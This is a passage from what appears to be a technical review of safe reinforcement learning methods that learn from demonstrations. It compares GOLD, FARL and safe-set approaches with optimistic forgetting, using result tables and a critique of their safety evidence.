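*Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a new policy instead of fine-tuning the old one. The method, GOLD, first trains a decision transformer, a large sequence model, on expert demonstrations. The frozen model then guides a much smaller student policy. As in jump-start reinforcement learning, the guide controls the start of each episode, and the student takes over earlier as training goes on.

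The student can try actions that the guide would never take, so the guide doesn't permanently limit the student's performance, but nothing takes over if those actions are dangerous. In the main version, the only safety mechanism is a fixed penalty on cost. That version trains the student with implicit Q-learning, which works better with data from a mixture of two policies.

The table gives return and cost after training. CVPO is a constrained algorithm that learned without a guide.

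| Task | Guide alone | Implicit Q-learning from scratch | CVPO from scratch | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450.3 / 40.4 | 630.7 / 17.5 | 502.5 / 7.4 | 688.3 / 3.2 |
| Car-Goal | 16.4 / 49.9 | 22.8 / 20.4 | 19.8 / 24.3 | 30.5 / 10.8 |
| Car-Button | 26.5 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 8.8 | 42.0 / 6.5 |
| Point-Push | 4.6 / 45.4 | 5.3 / 34.1 | 2.5 / 19.3 | 8.0 / 20.4 |
| Driving, Waymo scenes | 133.5 / 1.25 | 26.3 / 2.57 | 113.5 / 1.05 | 143.7 / 1.15 |

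GOLD had a higher average return and a lower average cost than its guide on all nine tasks that Li and colleagues tested, including the five shown here. In the driving task, which replays recorded traffic in a simulator, the guide succeeded in 54% of the scenes and GOLD in 73%. CVPO had a slightly lower cost than GOLD but succeeded in only 58%.

On the first four tasks, the guide was less safe than either method trained from scratch, although the experts it had imitated met the cost requirements. The student must therefore have learned much of its safety online, from a cost signal, while the guide brought it to places where reward was easier to find. The table covers only finished policies, so it doesn't show how many accidents happened during this learning.

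In the Marvel experiments, ordinary jump-starting stood in for GOLD, with much worse results. On BallCircle, the stand-in's final cost was 165.4, over eight times the limit, and its return was 1.6. It had a smaller guide and a different learning algorithm, so this isn't a direct test of GOLD. But Li and colleagues found that a weaker guide usually led to a lower return, which suggests that the approach depends heavily on good demonstrations.

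### Fine-tuning behind a frozen guard

*Failure-Aware RL* keeps a safety check in place while the policy changes. Its method, FARL, uses demonstrations of successful work, escapes from near-failures, and failures to train a task policy, a recovery policy, and a world model that predicts the results of actions. During online learning, FARL uses the world model to predict a few steps ahead before each action. If the predicted risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy.

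Only the task policy learns online. The world model stays frozen, and so does the recovery policy, because there is too little failure data to update it reliably. In tests where a real robot arm pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a simple form of soccer, the paper reports 73.1% fewer failures requiring human intervention and 11.3% better performance on average.

This is some of the strongest evidence that an agent can improve on its prior while having fewer accidents. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes that safe actions bring more reward on average than risky ones. This assumption is plausible for a robot arm, since a broken or lost object usually ends the task. It fails in the grid with the pit, where the dangerous route is faster and blocking it reduces the robot's reward by 2 units.

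A frozen guard can also put a new limit on performance, because it keeps blocking any harmless action that its world model wrongly predicts to be dangerous.

### How many demonstrations, and of what kind

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* studies agents that can gradually expand their safe behaviour. They learn a safe set, the states on successful trajectories, and each five-step plan must end in or near it. States in the set score 1, those one step away score 0.3, and those two steps away score 0.09. The plan's last state must score at least 0.2, so with a perfect model the agent could end a plan one step outside the set but not two. If the agent reaches the goal from there, the set grows.

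The learned safe set can also shrink during online learning. An agent with too few demonstrations often missed the goal, and each failure made the set smaller. Eventually the agent expected every move to be unsafe and stayed at the start, so online learning had reduced the best performance it could reach. In a simulated task where the robot had to go around a block, it needed at least 125 demonstrations to learn to reach the goal. In a task with a narrow passage, it needed at least 50. When the robot controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, none of the tested numbers of demonstrations was enough.

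The paper's remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the last 25 episodes from the training data if their return is too low. With this method, the robot could learn the block task from 25 demonstrations and the acceleration task from 125.

Forgetting failures may be dangerous if some of them were collisions, because the agent then loses its most recent evidence about where the hazards are. In the grid, it could forget that it had fallen into the pit. The paper reports returns but no violation counts, so we can't tell whether the agent reached the goal more often but also collided more. A safer version would keep every violation for training the risk estimate and delete the failed episodes only from the data for the safe set.

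Another experiment compared sources of demonstrations for the block task. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half violating the constraint. The agent that learned from a hand-written controller reached the goal sooner than the one that learned from varied, automatically discovered skills, partly because those skills had trouble stopping at the goal. But after 50 online episodes, the agent that learned from the discovered skills had a larger safe set.

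The automatic method still needed considerable guidance. Its reward depended on the distance to the goal, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for hitting the block, and training took four million steps. The paper argues that the varied data make exploration safer because the agent has learned more ways to fail. That is plausible, but an overconfident agent would also have a larger safe set, and only a count of collisions could show whether the agent is safer or just overconfident.
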